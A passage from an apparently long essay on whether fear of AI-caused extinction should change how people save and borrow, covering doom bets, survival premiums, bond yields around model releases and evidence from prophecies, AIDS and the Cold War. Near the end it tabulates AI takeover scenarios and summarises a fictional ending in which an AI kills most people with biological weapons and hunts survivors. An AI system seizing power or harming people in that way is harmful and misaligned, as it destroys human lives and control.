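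Leung proves a related result about ordinary death. Someone who leaves no bequest, has an income for life and can't borrow against it should spend all her savings before the longest age she could possibly reach, then live on her income. Her chance of still being alive eventually becomes so small that it isn't worth keeping savings for. In one of Milevsky and Huang's examples, a retiree with a pension worth 5% of her initial savings each year runs out of savings at about 90 if γ = 1 and at about 105 if γ = 8.

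AI risk may not follow this pattern, because the hazard could peak and then fall, leaving survivors with a long time to live. But in both cases, an income that continues regardless of savings makes it less dangerous to spend everything, and makes a small pot of savings easier to give up than a large one.

### The end-of-the-world bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist who dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, has bet against it with Yudkowsky. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky, if he is right about doom, can only use the money before it happens.

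The bet gave Yudkowsky $100 to spend in 2017, and he owes Caplan $200 in 2030 only if the world survives. If he spends about as much in 2030 as he did in 2017 and has no other way to borrow, he breaks even when the chance of doom by 2030 is 50%. If the world survives, Caplan doubles his money in 13 years, a real return of 5.5% a year. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

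Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. As a way to get money early, it hardly differs. If a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and doom would cancel either debt. The bank loan is therefore better for him however likely doom is. Choosing between two loans of the same size and length meets all three premises of the argument for ignoring doom, but choosing whether to borrow at all does not.

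So agreeing to the bet is weak evidence that Yudkowsky put doom above 50%. He also gave another reason for agreeing. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a firm view about the odds. Other readers pointed out that Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to remember the debt and be able to pay it.

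In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colburn had taken the same side as Yudkowsky, receiving $250 and agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. The money doubles in under four years, a real interest rate of more than 19% a year. Like Yudkowsky, Colburn needs a 50% chance of doom to break even, but within four years instead of thirteen.

Caplan also remarked that he had never met anyone who feared AI doom and was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. For someone who has no ordinary impatience and spends evenly over time, borrowing makes sense only if the real interest rate is lower than the hazard rate. The 35-year-old's hazard rate is 2.2%, and few lenders would offer her a real rate below that. Borrowing on a credit card at 15% above inflation would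 make sense only if she put the chance of doom within ten years at 75% or more. Even with a 50% chance of doom in five years and free credit, the person with $5 million gained only 3% by spending early. Caplan has a fair point about people who are 90% sure of doom within a few years, but most people who worry about AI are far less sure.

The return on savings also matters. According to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar now than keeping it until after 2050. But a dollar that earns 4% a year above inflation from 2026 will be worth about $2.56 in 2050. For a patient person who expects to spend about as much then as now, doom alone would justify spending the dollar today only if the chance of doom by 2050 were above 61%. Part of the article's reasoning is that many goods will be cheap or free by then. When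 a commenter objected that investments might grow enormously, its author replied that the advice was for young people saving for a retirement in a world much like that of 2026.

### What the formula leaves out

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that AGI would very likely end in catastrophe if people built it reasonably soon. He still advises readers to do "most (but not all)" of the retirement saving they normally would.

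Mowshowitz's main reason is that pleasure bought early wears off. Living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day, a month or perhaps a year, he says, but then it starts to feel empty. In the formula, the fifth year of spending $182,000 is as enjoyable as the first. If he is right, the later years are worth less and the best plan is closer to level spending. He bases this on his own model of how people feel, not on data, and he admits that people differ. His argument also supports doing some things early, and he suggests the most important items on a bucket list. A trip that someone has wanted for years doesn't wear off the way a permanently more expensive life might.

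He also thinks that being unprepared for a normal future does harm well before that future arrives. It causes stress, worries the people who depend on the saver, and makes it harder for her to admit she was wrong about AI. These harms don't appear in an equation where savings are useful only once spent.

Mowshowitz also argues that money in a retirement account is easier to withdraw than it looks. An American who empties one early typically pays income tax and a 10% penalty, and he reckons that the process takes about a week. On the 35-year-old's $50,000, the penalty would be $5,000, and after enough years the account's tax advantages are worth more than that. Savers can also take their own contributions out of a Roth IRA, which they fund from taxed income, at any time without tax or penalty. If the 35-year-old saves now, she can still spend most of the money before the end as long as she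 gets enough warning, but she loses the whole account if doom comes suddenly.

Mowshowitz is more cautious about debt, and advises against taking on much of it apart from a mortgage. Someone who means to repay a loan due in 2033 has to start preparing well before then, so she has less extra to spend than the size of the loan suggests. He applies this even to Yudkowsky's view, which he summarises as AGI being very likely by 2050 and almost certain to kill everyone. A person who believes that could still have a good chance of being alive when the loan falls due. Mowshowitz would change his advice for someone who was extremely confident that AI would transform the world very soon and also had a good use for the money.

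## Whether savings pay extra for the risk of extinction

The case for spending early assumed that savings earn the same return however likely doom is. But a bank that expects one in five borrowers to default usually charges all of them more interest, and savers who think the world may end could likewise want a higher return. If they got it, the friend who says to ignore doom might be right about how much to save as well as what to hold.

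### The return at which doom cancels

Suppose the 35-year-old saves one more dollar now and spends the proceeds after the danger date. As before, c₁ and c₂ are her yearly spending before and after that date, and p is the chance of doom. Saving the dollar costs her c₁^(−γ) of utility. If the world survives, the dollar grows to R dollars after inflation, and each of them adds c₂^(−γ). If doom comes, she gets nothing. Leaving ordinary impatience aside, she is saving the right amount when

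c₁^(−γ) = (1 − p)·R·c₂^(−γ)

Economists call a condition like this an *Euler equation*. When R = 1, it gives the ratio of early to late spending that implied she should cut her contributions.

Now let R₀ be the return she would earn if nobody feared doom, and suppose that fear of doom raises it to R₀/(1 − p). Then (1 − p)·R is just R₀, and the condition becomes

c₁^(−γ) = R₀·c₂^(−γ)

The chance of doom no longer appears in the condition. Someone who earned R₀ and was certain to survive would face the same condition, so the saver should divide her spending between early and late years as that person would, whatever the value of γ and for any chance of doom short of certainty.

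The *survival premium* is the extra return that would compensate a saver for the chance that she won't survive to spend her savings. If the chance of doom is 20%, her savings have to end up 1.25 times as large as they otherwise would, which takes about 2.3 extra percentage points a year over ten years. If the chance is 50%, they have to end up twice as large, which takes about 7.2 extra points a year.

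| Chance of doom before she needs the money | Savings must be larger by a factor of | Extra return needed over 10 years | Extra return needed over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.5 points a year | 0.2 points a year |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.3 points a year | 0.7 points a year |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2 points a year | 2.3 points a year |
| 90% | 10 | 25.9 points a year | 8.0 points a year |

The last column matters for retirement money. If a saver thinks the danger will have passed in ten years but won't touch the account for thirty, an extra 0.7 percentage points of return a year over all thirty years would make up for a 20% risk of extinction.

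With logarithmic utility and no premium, the best plan for the person with $5 million and a 50% chance of doom in five years was to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. Suppose instead that she already has the whole $5 million in hand, and that the premium doubles whatever she carries past the danger date. She can then spend $182,000 a year for all fifty years, as evenly as if there were no danger. But she carries only about $4.1 million past the date, compared with $4.5 million for someone who had never heard of doom, because she can set aside fewer dollars when her savings will double.

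### Why an insurer can't provide the premium

Retirees can buy something very like a survival premium against their own deaths. Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) considers a person who doesn't know how long she will live and doesn't want to leave an inheritance. She can buy an *annuity*, a contract that pays her only while she is alive. Yaari showed that if annuities are fair, meaning that the insurer passes on everything it gains from deaths, she should put all her savings into them. The risk of dying then has no effect on how fast her spending should grow from year to year.

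If 100 elderly people each put $1,000 into a pool for a year and five of them die, the 95 survivors share $100,000. Each gets about $1,053 before interest, which is $1,000/(1 − p), where p is the 5% chance of dying. The extra $53 comes from the deposits of the five who died, who no longer need the money.

Now suppose 100 savers each put $1,000 into a pool for ten years, because they see a 20% chance of doom in that time. Nobody collects if doom comes, but if it doesn't, all 100 claim their share, and before interest the pool holds $1,000 for each of them. Each needs $1,250 to make up for the 20% risk of collecting nothing. The insurer would have to find another $25,000 with no forfeited savings to draw on, and a larger pool would have a larger shortfall.

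An individual can still earn the premium by lending to someone who disagrees with her about the odds, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky. But the premium then goes to the person who isn't worried. The 35-year-old shares Yudkowsky's worry, yet by saving she becomes a lender like Caplan.

Savers as a group can earn more only if borrowers pay more, so the survival premium would have to come through higher real interest rates.

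### Why fear and hope would both raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates would rise if investors expected doom, because people would save less and borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. Expecting explosive growth would also raise rates. People who expect to be far richer in a few years want to save less now, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then.

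The equation for how fast a household's spending should grow also gives the interest rate, once it describes the average household and r is on the left:

r = ρ + h + γ·g

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) work through a case with γ = 1, ordinary impatience of 1% a year (ρ) and no hazard of doom (h = 0). If spending per person grows by 1% a year (g), the real interest rate is 2%. If it grows by 30% a year, the rate is 31%. If everyone shared the 35-year-old's 2.2% yearly hazard of doom, the 2% rate would rise to 4.2%.

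Interest rates rise by the full hazard only if total spending each year is fixed. In that case, people try to bring spending forward but can't, so rates rise until they no longer want to. In a real economy, companies could build fewer factories and households could consume more immediately. Spending would then grow more slowly, and rates would rise by less than the hazard.

The effect of doom risk on real interest rates depends less on the details of the model than the effect of expected growth does. Chow and colleagues find the doom effect in every class of model they consider. Growth might leave rates unchanged if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep an extra dollar valuable even to the rich. Their new data, however, concern growth, and combine inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts covering 89 countries. A later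 version of their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), concludes that higher expectations of long-term growth cause higher long-term real rates.

Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because a household that could end up either very rich or rather poor saves more as a precaution. In the simplest version of the formula, this subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth, the reduction is 2 points, almost enough to offset a 2.2% hazard. The risk of a disaster short of doom can also lower the return on safe bonds, because the bonds still pay when survivors badly need the money. Andrew Chen has studied this case.

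### What bond yields did when new models came out

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the borrower repays. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracks the yields of US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the theory, long-term yields should have risen if the releases had made investors more afraid of doom or more hopeful of explosive growth.

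Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after a release. Yields also fell on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi separated the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them by using Metaculus, a forecasting website where people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the encouraging releases, and the changes around the disappointing ones were small enough to be chance.

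Thirty releases is a small sample, and 16 of them came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap considerably. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Falls as large as those they found between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after it would rarely occur by chance, even allowing for the number of bonds they tested. When they widened the period to 30 days either side, the result for all releases together no longer passed that test, though the result for the encouraging ones did. Leaving out any two or three releases didn't reverse it.

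Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that an average release cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either doom or an economy so abundant that money stops mattering, by about 0.1 percentage points. Alternatively, with γ = 2, each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 points a year. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.9 points, more than the 35-year-old's entire hazard. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these numbers look surprisingly large and that the model is too simple.

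If two bonds pay on the same date, doom makes both worthless, so its probability doesn't affect the ratio of their prices. For the same reason, the saver can ignore doom when she chooses between two funds. But the price of ordinary government bonds rose relative to TIPS around the releases, most clearly at long maturities, so the chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only thing that changed. Investors must also have changed their expectations for the worlds that survive, and they may have come to expect less inflation there.

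Another explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the real return on safe assets falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while many other people's labour loses value. Those people expect to be poorer, so they want to save more and accept a low return for safety. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found the opposite result because households in its model compete for wealth, which will determine who controls AI labour.

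In the 2026 model, the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. That extra return makes up for the chance that shares do badly in a world that survives, so it isn't a survival premium. Doom lowers the value of shares and bonds in the same proportion if they pay on the same date, so a survival premium would raise both returns alike.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. Rich households may save much of what they gain from AI, or good news about AI may make the US government look more likely to pay its debts. They find little support for the second idea, since the cost of insuring against a US default shows no clear pattern around the releases. Their data can't settle which explanation is right, but good news about AI has not so far raised the return on safe savings the way either fear or hope should have.

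### What the yields of late 2026 could contain

Real yields are high nonetheless. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Four days later, Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure. Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75% in March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. The thirty-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, passed 5.61% on 29 September, a level last seen in 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026).

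The part of the 2.95% yield that could be a survival premium depends on what the yield would be without any fear of doom. If it would be 2%, as in the example with 1% growth and γ = 1, the premium could be just under one percentage point, enough to compensate savers for a 9% chance of doom over ten years. With γ = 2, the same example gives an ordinary rate of 3%, which leaves no premium. If the entire 2.95% were premium, it would compensate for a 25% chance over ten years, but that assumes savers would otherwise lend for no real return. They accepted negative real returns during the pandemic, in very unusual conditions.

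The timing of the rise gives little support to the larger figures. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the *natural rate*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But over the three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a cumulative 0.23 to 0.35 points. They took the release dates from Andrews and Farboodi and a related study, so the evidence partly overlaps. News about government deficits accounts for perhaps a fifth of the rise, and they regard the rest as a puzzle.

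The rise in yields during 2026 may have more ordinary causes. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain much of it. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and concluded that much of the rise came from investors expecting higher short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Heavy corporate borrowing has probably contributed too. Halperin thinks that technology companies' demand for money to build data centres was already pushing rates up in March.

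Bond yields could include a survival premium too small to detect. If investors treated the Forecasting Research Institute's entire 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as a chance of doom, the premium would be about 0.2 percentage points a year. Bond yields can move more than that in a week for other reasons.

Halperin takes the level of yields as a sign that investors aren't confident that transformative AI is coming soon. Yields are weaker evidence about doom. A trader who foresees doom can profit from betting on higher interest rates only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Otherwise the sensible response is to spend more and leave the bond market alone. A few thousand people doing that would not visibly change world interest rates, and it might take tens of millions.

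### Saving with more fear than the market

The 35-year-old doesn't have to work out how much of the 2.95% compensates for the risk of doom. A neighbour with the same job, savings and tastes but no fear of AI can buy the same bonds at the same yield. The yield affects the case for saving in the same way for both of them, and she still has a 20% chance of never using the money. At most, the market compensates her for the average investor's fear, not for any fear she has beyond that.

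Suppose investors put the chance of doom at q and returns fully reflect it. For someone who puts it at p, the best ratio of spending before the danger date to spending after it becomes

c₁/c₂ = ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(1/γ)

She should spend evenly if p and q are equal, and spend more before the date if p is higher. The table applies this to her usual $6,000 contribution, with a 20% chance of doom in ten years. It assumes that only her new contributions earn the premium and that savings otherwise just keep up with inflation.

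| Chance of doom that returns pay her for | Best yearly contribution, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $900 | $3,500 | $4,800 |
| 5% | $0 | $2,100 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $600 | $3,300 | $4,600 | $5,200 |
| 20% | $5,700 | $5,700 | $5,700 | $5,700 |

If other investors shared her fear and returns were high enough to compensate her for the risk, she should contribute $5,700 whatever her risk aversion, almost as much as if she saw no risk of doom. Evidence from bond yields suggests that one of the first two rows is more realistic. In that case, she should save less than usual if γ is between 2 and 8, but still stop saving altogether if γ = 1.

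Caplan, by contrast, thinks AI doom is much less likely than even a mildly worried investor does. If bonds pay any survival premium, he collects it for a risk he doesn't believe in, which gives him a reason to postpone more of his spending.

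## How people save when they expect to die or the world to end

The formulas describe what a saver should do if she maximizes expected utility. People who expect an early death or the end of the world may behave quite differently. The best evidence on what they do comes from dangers other than AI: a prophecy with a specific date, the AIDS epidemic and the Cold War.

### Five dollars now or $500 after the end of the world

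Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He predicted that God would take a chosen few to heaven on 21 May 2011, and that everyone else would face five months of earthquakes and chaos before the world was destroyed on 21 October. His followers expected to have no use for money after 21 May, whether they went to heaven or stayed on earth.

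In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues tested whether the followers really believed the prophecy. On two Sundays that May, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California. They showed each volunteer 50 amounts between $1 and $500, and the volunteer marked each one they would rather receive in four weeks than get $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the volunteer's choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the amounts from a bag. Volunteers who had marked that amount got a cheque for it, payable in four weeks, and the others got $5 at once. Nobody could gain by giving a false answer, because the answers didn't affect which amount was drawn.

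The comparison group came from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day but believe nobody can know the date.

The analysis covers 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists. It excludes a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers and two people who were only observers. Of the 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 today to any later amount below $500, and the other would wait for $200. The median Adventist would wait for $7.

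Asking for $7 in four weeks instead of $5 today is within the normal range for such experiments, though it may look impatient. If the followers were as impatient as the median Adventist, a follower who gave the prophecy a probability p should have wanted 7/(1 − p) dollars to wait.

| Belief that the world ends on 21 May | Smallest later payment worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7 |
| 20% | $8.75 |
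| 50% | $14 |
| 90% | $70 |
| 98.6% | $500 |

The followers therefore acted as if they were at least 98.6% sure. They made their choices in private, so they weren't showing off to one another. The Adventists' answers also make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood the task or doubted that the later cheque would be good.

About half of the people approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some refused because the study seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing from the sample. Followers also had a religious reason to refuse the later money, which people who fear AI don't have. Even in private, accepting $500 to be paid in June might have felt like admitting doubt to God. Augenblick and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people choose to believe completely because only complete belief earns salvation.

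To test whether a higher cost would weaken that belief, the researchers gave some volunteers a 50% chance that their choice would count and others a 6% chance. A sceptic would calculate that refusing every later payment cost the first group about $37 each on average and the second less than $5. The followers' answers were much the same in both groups, but there were so few people that only a large difference would have shown up. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering much more than $500.

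The followers chose between money before doom and money after it, like a saver deciding how much to put aside. Their responses matched the formulas, but they were nearly certain of doom. A 20% chance of doom would have raised the answer only from $7 to $8.75, which would be hard to detect among 29 people whose answers averaged about $20.

The Adventists were more like the 35-year-old saver. On average, they saw about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes. Their answers looked ordinary, which makes sense because a 40% risk spread evenly over forty years is only about 0.1% in any four weeks. That adds less than a cent to the $7. Their pension contributions would have revealed more, but the experiment didn't cover those.

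When 21 May passed quietly, members of an online forum about the prophecy began moving the deadline. One proposed midnight in Jerusalem, and when that passed, another pointed out that daylight saving time allowed an extra hour. On 23 May Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Followers who had emptied their bank accounts for the first date had no money left, unlike the person with $5 million who renewed her forecast every five years and kept most of her money each time.

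### When the danger of dying young recedes

In 2002 a 35-year-old man in Malawi had a less than 86% chance of living another five years, according to *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*. That is about a 3% risk of death a year from all causes, higher than the 2.2% a year that the 35-year-old saver attributes to AI. By 2017 the five-year survival chance for a man of that age had recovered to 96%, and researchers credit free AIDS treatment for most of the recovery.

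The Malawian government began offering AIDS treatment at nine clinics in June 2004 and had extended it to nearly 300 by the end of 2010. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler measured the road distance from each household in a long-running survey to the nearest clinic. They then compared how saving changed in nearby and more distant households once treatment arrived. Saving in the two groups had followed similar trends before then.

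Halving the distance, which meant living about six kilometres closer for the average respondent, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. People's answers about their own risk of dying also implied that they expected to live six years longer. Combining the two results, Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of expected life raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points.

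The effect on saving was about as large among people without HIV, so it can't have come mainly from patients regaining their health. Reported earnings didn't change either. Better mental health might explain some of the extra saving, because people who worry less about AIDS may plan better or work more productively.

In theory, expecting a longer life could raise or lower saving. A longer life means more years of old age to pay for, but it can also mean more healthy years in which to earn the money. In Malawi, the first effect, or something like it, seems to have been stronger.

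If the 35-year-old would otherwise live to 90, a 20% chance of doom when she is 45 takes nine years off her life expectancy. If her saving responded as strongly as the Malawians' did, by 0.2 percentage points for each year of life expectancy, her saving rate would fall by roughly 1.8 points, and her yearly contribution would drop from $6,000 to about $4,900. The formula gives a similar figure for someone with a risk aversion of 8. But most of the Malawians were poor farmers with little access to credit, and the survey followed them for at most two years after treatment arrived, so the comparison doesn't show that her risk aversion is 8.

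Clinics change more than people's expectations, but an experiment can change expectations directly. The working-paper version of *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen Malawians aged 45 and over received information about mortality risks. People there are often too pessimistic about their own survival. A year later, those who had received the information were investing more in agriculture than those who hadn't. This is a form of saving, because a farmer who buys livestock or improves land gives up spending now for a later return.

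Studies of education point the same way. Chow and colleagues cite research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey on Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This effect is large, but it isn't a measure of saving, and it may also reflect the risk of disability, since a degree loses value if the disease leaves someone too ill to work many years before it kills them. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy was associated with a 3% rise in years of schooling.

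Evidence from richer countries is weaker. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that Americans who were more pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income. Chow and colleagues report that the link remained after Heimer's team controlled for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. But the team compared different people at one time, and pessimism might come from poor health or money troubles that also make it harder to save.

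Personal death also leaves heirs and a working economy behind. A Malawian who died of AIDS could leave savings for his children to spend. Doom would remove that reason to save too, so the Malawian evidence may understate how strongly parents would respond to it, as Growiec and Prettner's model implies. The evidence is more applicable to a childless saver who cares only about her own spending.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

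The Cold War threatened heirs and economies too. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989, only 29% gave that answer.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) suggested that Americans saved less when a catastrophic nuclear war seemed more likely. He tested the idea by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving.

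Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, looked for the same pattern among individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving rather than drawing down their savings. Their saving had also changed less favourably, and their plans for future saving were lower relative to what they already saved. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

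Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, re-examined national saving figures for 1948 to 1993. They measured expectations of war using opinion polls and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. They found that expecting nuclear war significantly reduced saving for much of the period.

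In all three studies, the hypothesis or the finding is that more fear means less saving. Chow and colleagues describe most of this research as showing the opposite, that Americans who saw a greater risk of nuclear war saved more. But they do report that across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where more people feared war. The Doomsday Clock may have caused the confusion, because it shows fewer minutes to midnight when the danger is greater. If saving rises with the number of minutes, it falls with fear.

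None of this proves that fear caused people to save less. Someone deep in debt may feel gloomy about world affairs as well as money. In the national figures, fear of war rose and fell alongside inflation, taxes and interest rates, and it swung widely only a few times in forty-five years.

Chow and colleagues point out that even a full-scale nuclear war might not kill everyone, and that scientists disagree about how much damage it would do. A person who expected to survive in a damaged country might want to save more as a precaution, or might spend savings on tinned food and a shelter. If both motives were at work, the surveys measured only their net effect. The surveys can't show how strongly people would respond to a threat they all regarded as certain extinction.

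People who discuss AI risk also tell a story about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that its employees "famously" paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He gives no source. Even if the story is true, the employees may not have saved less overall, since they could have used the money to pay off a house. Mowshowitz thinks their attitude was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but he doesn't think a risk like that should radically change most people's lives.

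### Share prices in October 1962

Investors faced a much more immediate danger during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles on the evening of 22 October 1962, and American share prices fell the next day. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, found that the fall was smaller than some one-day declines that May and June. One estimate they quote puts the total drop during the crisis at about 7%, most of which the market had recovered by the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down.

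Canada and Mexico would also have been in danger, but their markets reacted even less. Between 1960 and 1965, Canadian shares had eleven days worse than any during the crisis. In Mexico, none of the crisis days was among the twenty worst, and shares rose on 23 October.

Burdekin and Siklos think investors saw only a very small chance of a nuclear exchange. Prices may already have included some of the fear, since Americans had lived with talk of nuclear war for years and tension over Cuba had been building since early 1962. The researchers do find that rising uncertainty was linked to bigger losses on the worst trading days in all three countries. But they measure uncertainty by how extreme recent price movements had been, which reflects nervous trading better than it reflects the odds of war.

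Small price falls would not prove that investors felt safe, because some may have reasoned like the trader in Cashin's story. Burdekin and Siklos also doubt that *short selling*, a way to profit when a share price falls, would have paid off after a nuclear war.

Differences between companies are more informative. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Finer, who used then-secret intelligence assessments to identify the company headquarters most exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. If war meant the end of everyone, being based in a safer city than Miami would not protect a company's value. Investors must therefore have been thinking, at least partly, about a war that some companies and shareholders would survive.

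Government bond yields suggest something similar. If investors had seen a 5% chance that everyone would die within days, the yield on a six-month bond would have had to rise by about 10 percentage points a year to compensate them. The yield on a ten-year bond would have had to rise by only about half a point, because the compensation would be spread over more years. The ten-year yield should therefore have fallen sharply relative to the six-month yield. But Burdekin and Siklos show that the ten-year yield minus the six-month yield was fairly stable and jumped upwards on some days. That fits better with investors wanting safe, short-term bonds in case of a disaster they would survive.

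People could also respond in ways that cost no money. Burdekin and Siklos cite research by Raschky and Wang, who found that births rose nine months after the crisis in states closer to Cuba and in those with more military installations, and who attribute the rise to people caring less about the future and having more sex. In Florida, the increase was less than 0.2 births per thousand women, so few couples can have changed their behaviour in a way that led to a birth.

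### Why a frightened person might go on saving

In 1983, about half of American adults told pollsters there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. If the chance of doom is that high, the 35-year-old should stop contributing to her pension unless she is very risk-averse. If half the country had treated world war as doom and acted this way, American saving would have collapsed. It didn't, even if fear did reduce it somewhat.

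Many of those people probably expected to survive a war and to need money afterwards. Others may not have believed their own answers. A person loses nothing by telling a pollster "50%", and can say it to express alarm without having thought about the odds. Camping's followers acted on their stated beliefs when money was at stake, but they had organised much of their lives around the prophecy.

Fear can also fade before it affects anyone's finances. Baranov and Kohler describe a study by Thornton, who found that learning their HIV status changed people's beliefs about it only briefly. She detected no effect on their saving, spending or work. Because the change in beliefs didn't last, this doesn't show that people ignore a lasting change in how long they expect to live.

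People may also keep saving out of habit. Employers usually deduct pension contributions from each month's pay until the employee acts to stop them. The 35-year-old would gain so little by stopping that she might not bother, even if she believes in a 20% risk and understands the formula.

Finally, she may be planning only for worlds that survive, as Ustice suggested, and so be saving as if there were no danger.

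A version of the Camping experiment with a later payment date could separate some of these explanations. Suppose a researcher offers the 35-year-old and her unworried neighbour either $1,000 now or a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. If the neighbour wants $1,500 to wait and the two are otherwise alike, she should want $1,875. If she asks for that much but has never changed her pension contributions, habit is a likely reason she has left them alone. If she asks for $1,500, she may not believe in her 20%, or she may believe it but plan only for survival. Her choices about money could be the same in both cases, so the researcher would need to test another kind of choice, such as whether she would take a pay cut for a job that might make AI safer.

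## Is money worthless in every bad outcome?

One premise of the argument for ignoring doom is that money buys nothing after doom, which is true by definition because that is what "doom" means here. But it is unclear how many of the outcomes people fear fit that definition.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, Growiec and Prettner (2025) count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom. The 35-year-old needs a narrower definition of doom. If having saved more or invested differently would make her better off in some outcome, that outcome counts as a surviving world, however grim it is.

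The time spans in the table are rough guesses, because most of these things have never happened.

| Outcome | Money in accounts | Food, land and tools | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | No help | No help | Doom |
| AI takes over and seizes all property | No help | Little or none | Doom, even if she lives |
| AI takes over but respects human property | Helps, perhaps for decades | Land helps too | Surviving world |
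| Humans gradually lose control while markets run | Helps for years, then less as necessities run short | Land may help for longer | Surviving world until money can't buy necessities |
| A small group seizes power | Helps if the group respects old property | Food helps for weeks; the group could take land | Surviving world unless the group takes everything |
| Banks fail but people rebuild | Little help until banks reopen | Food helps for weeks, land and tools for years | Surviving world |

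In the simplest case, sudden extinction, money is worthless and stockpiles don't help either. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how a race to build AI might go, an AI kills most people within hours using biological weapons. Its drones then hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

### Takeover with people still alive

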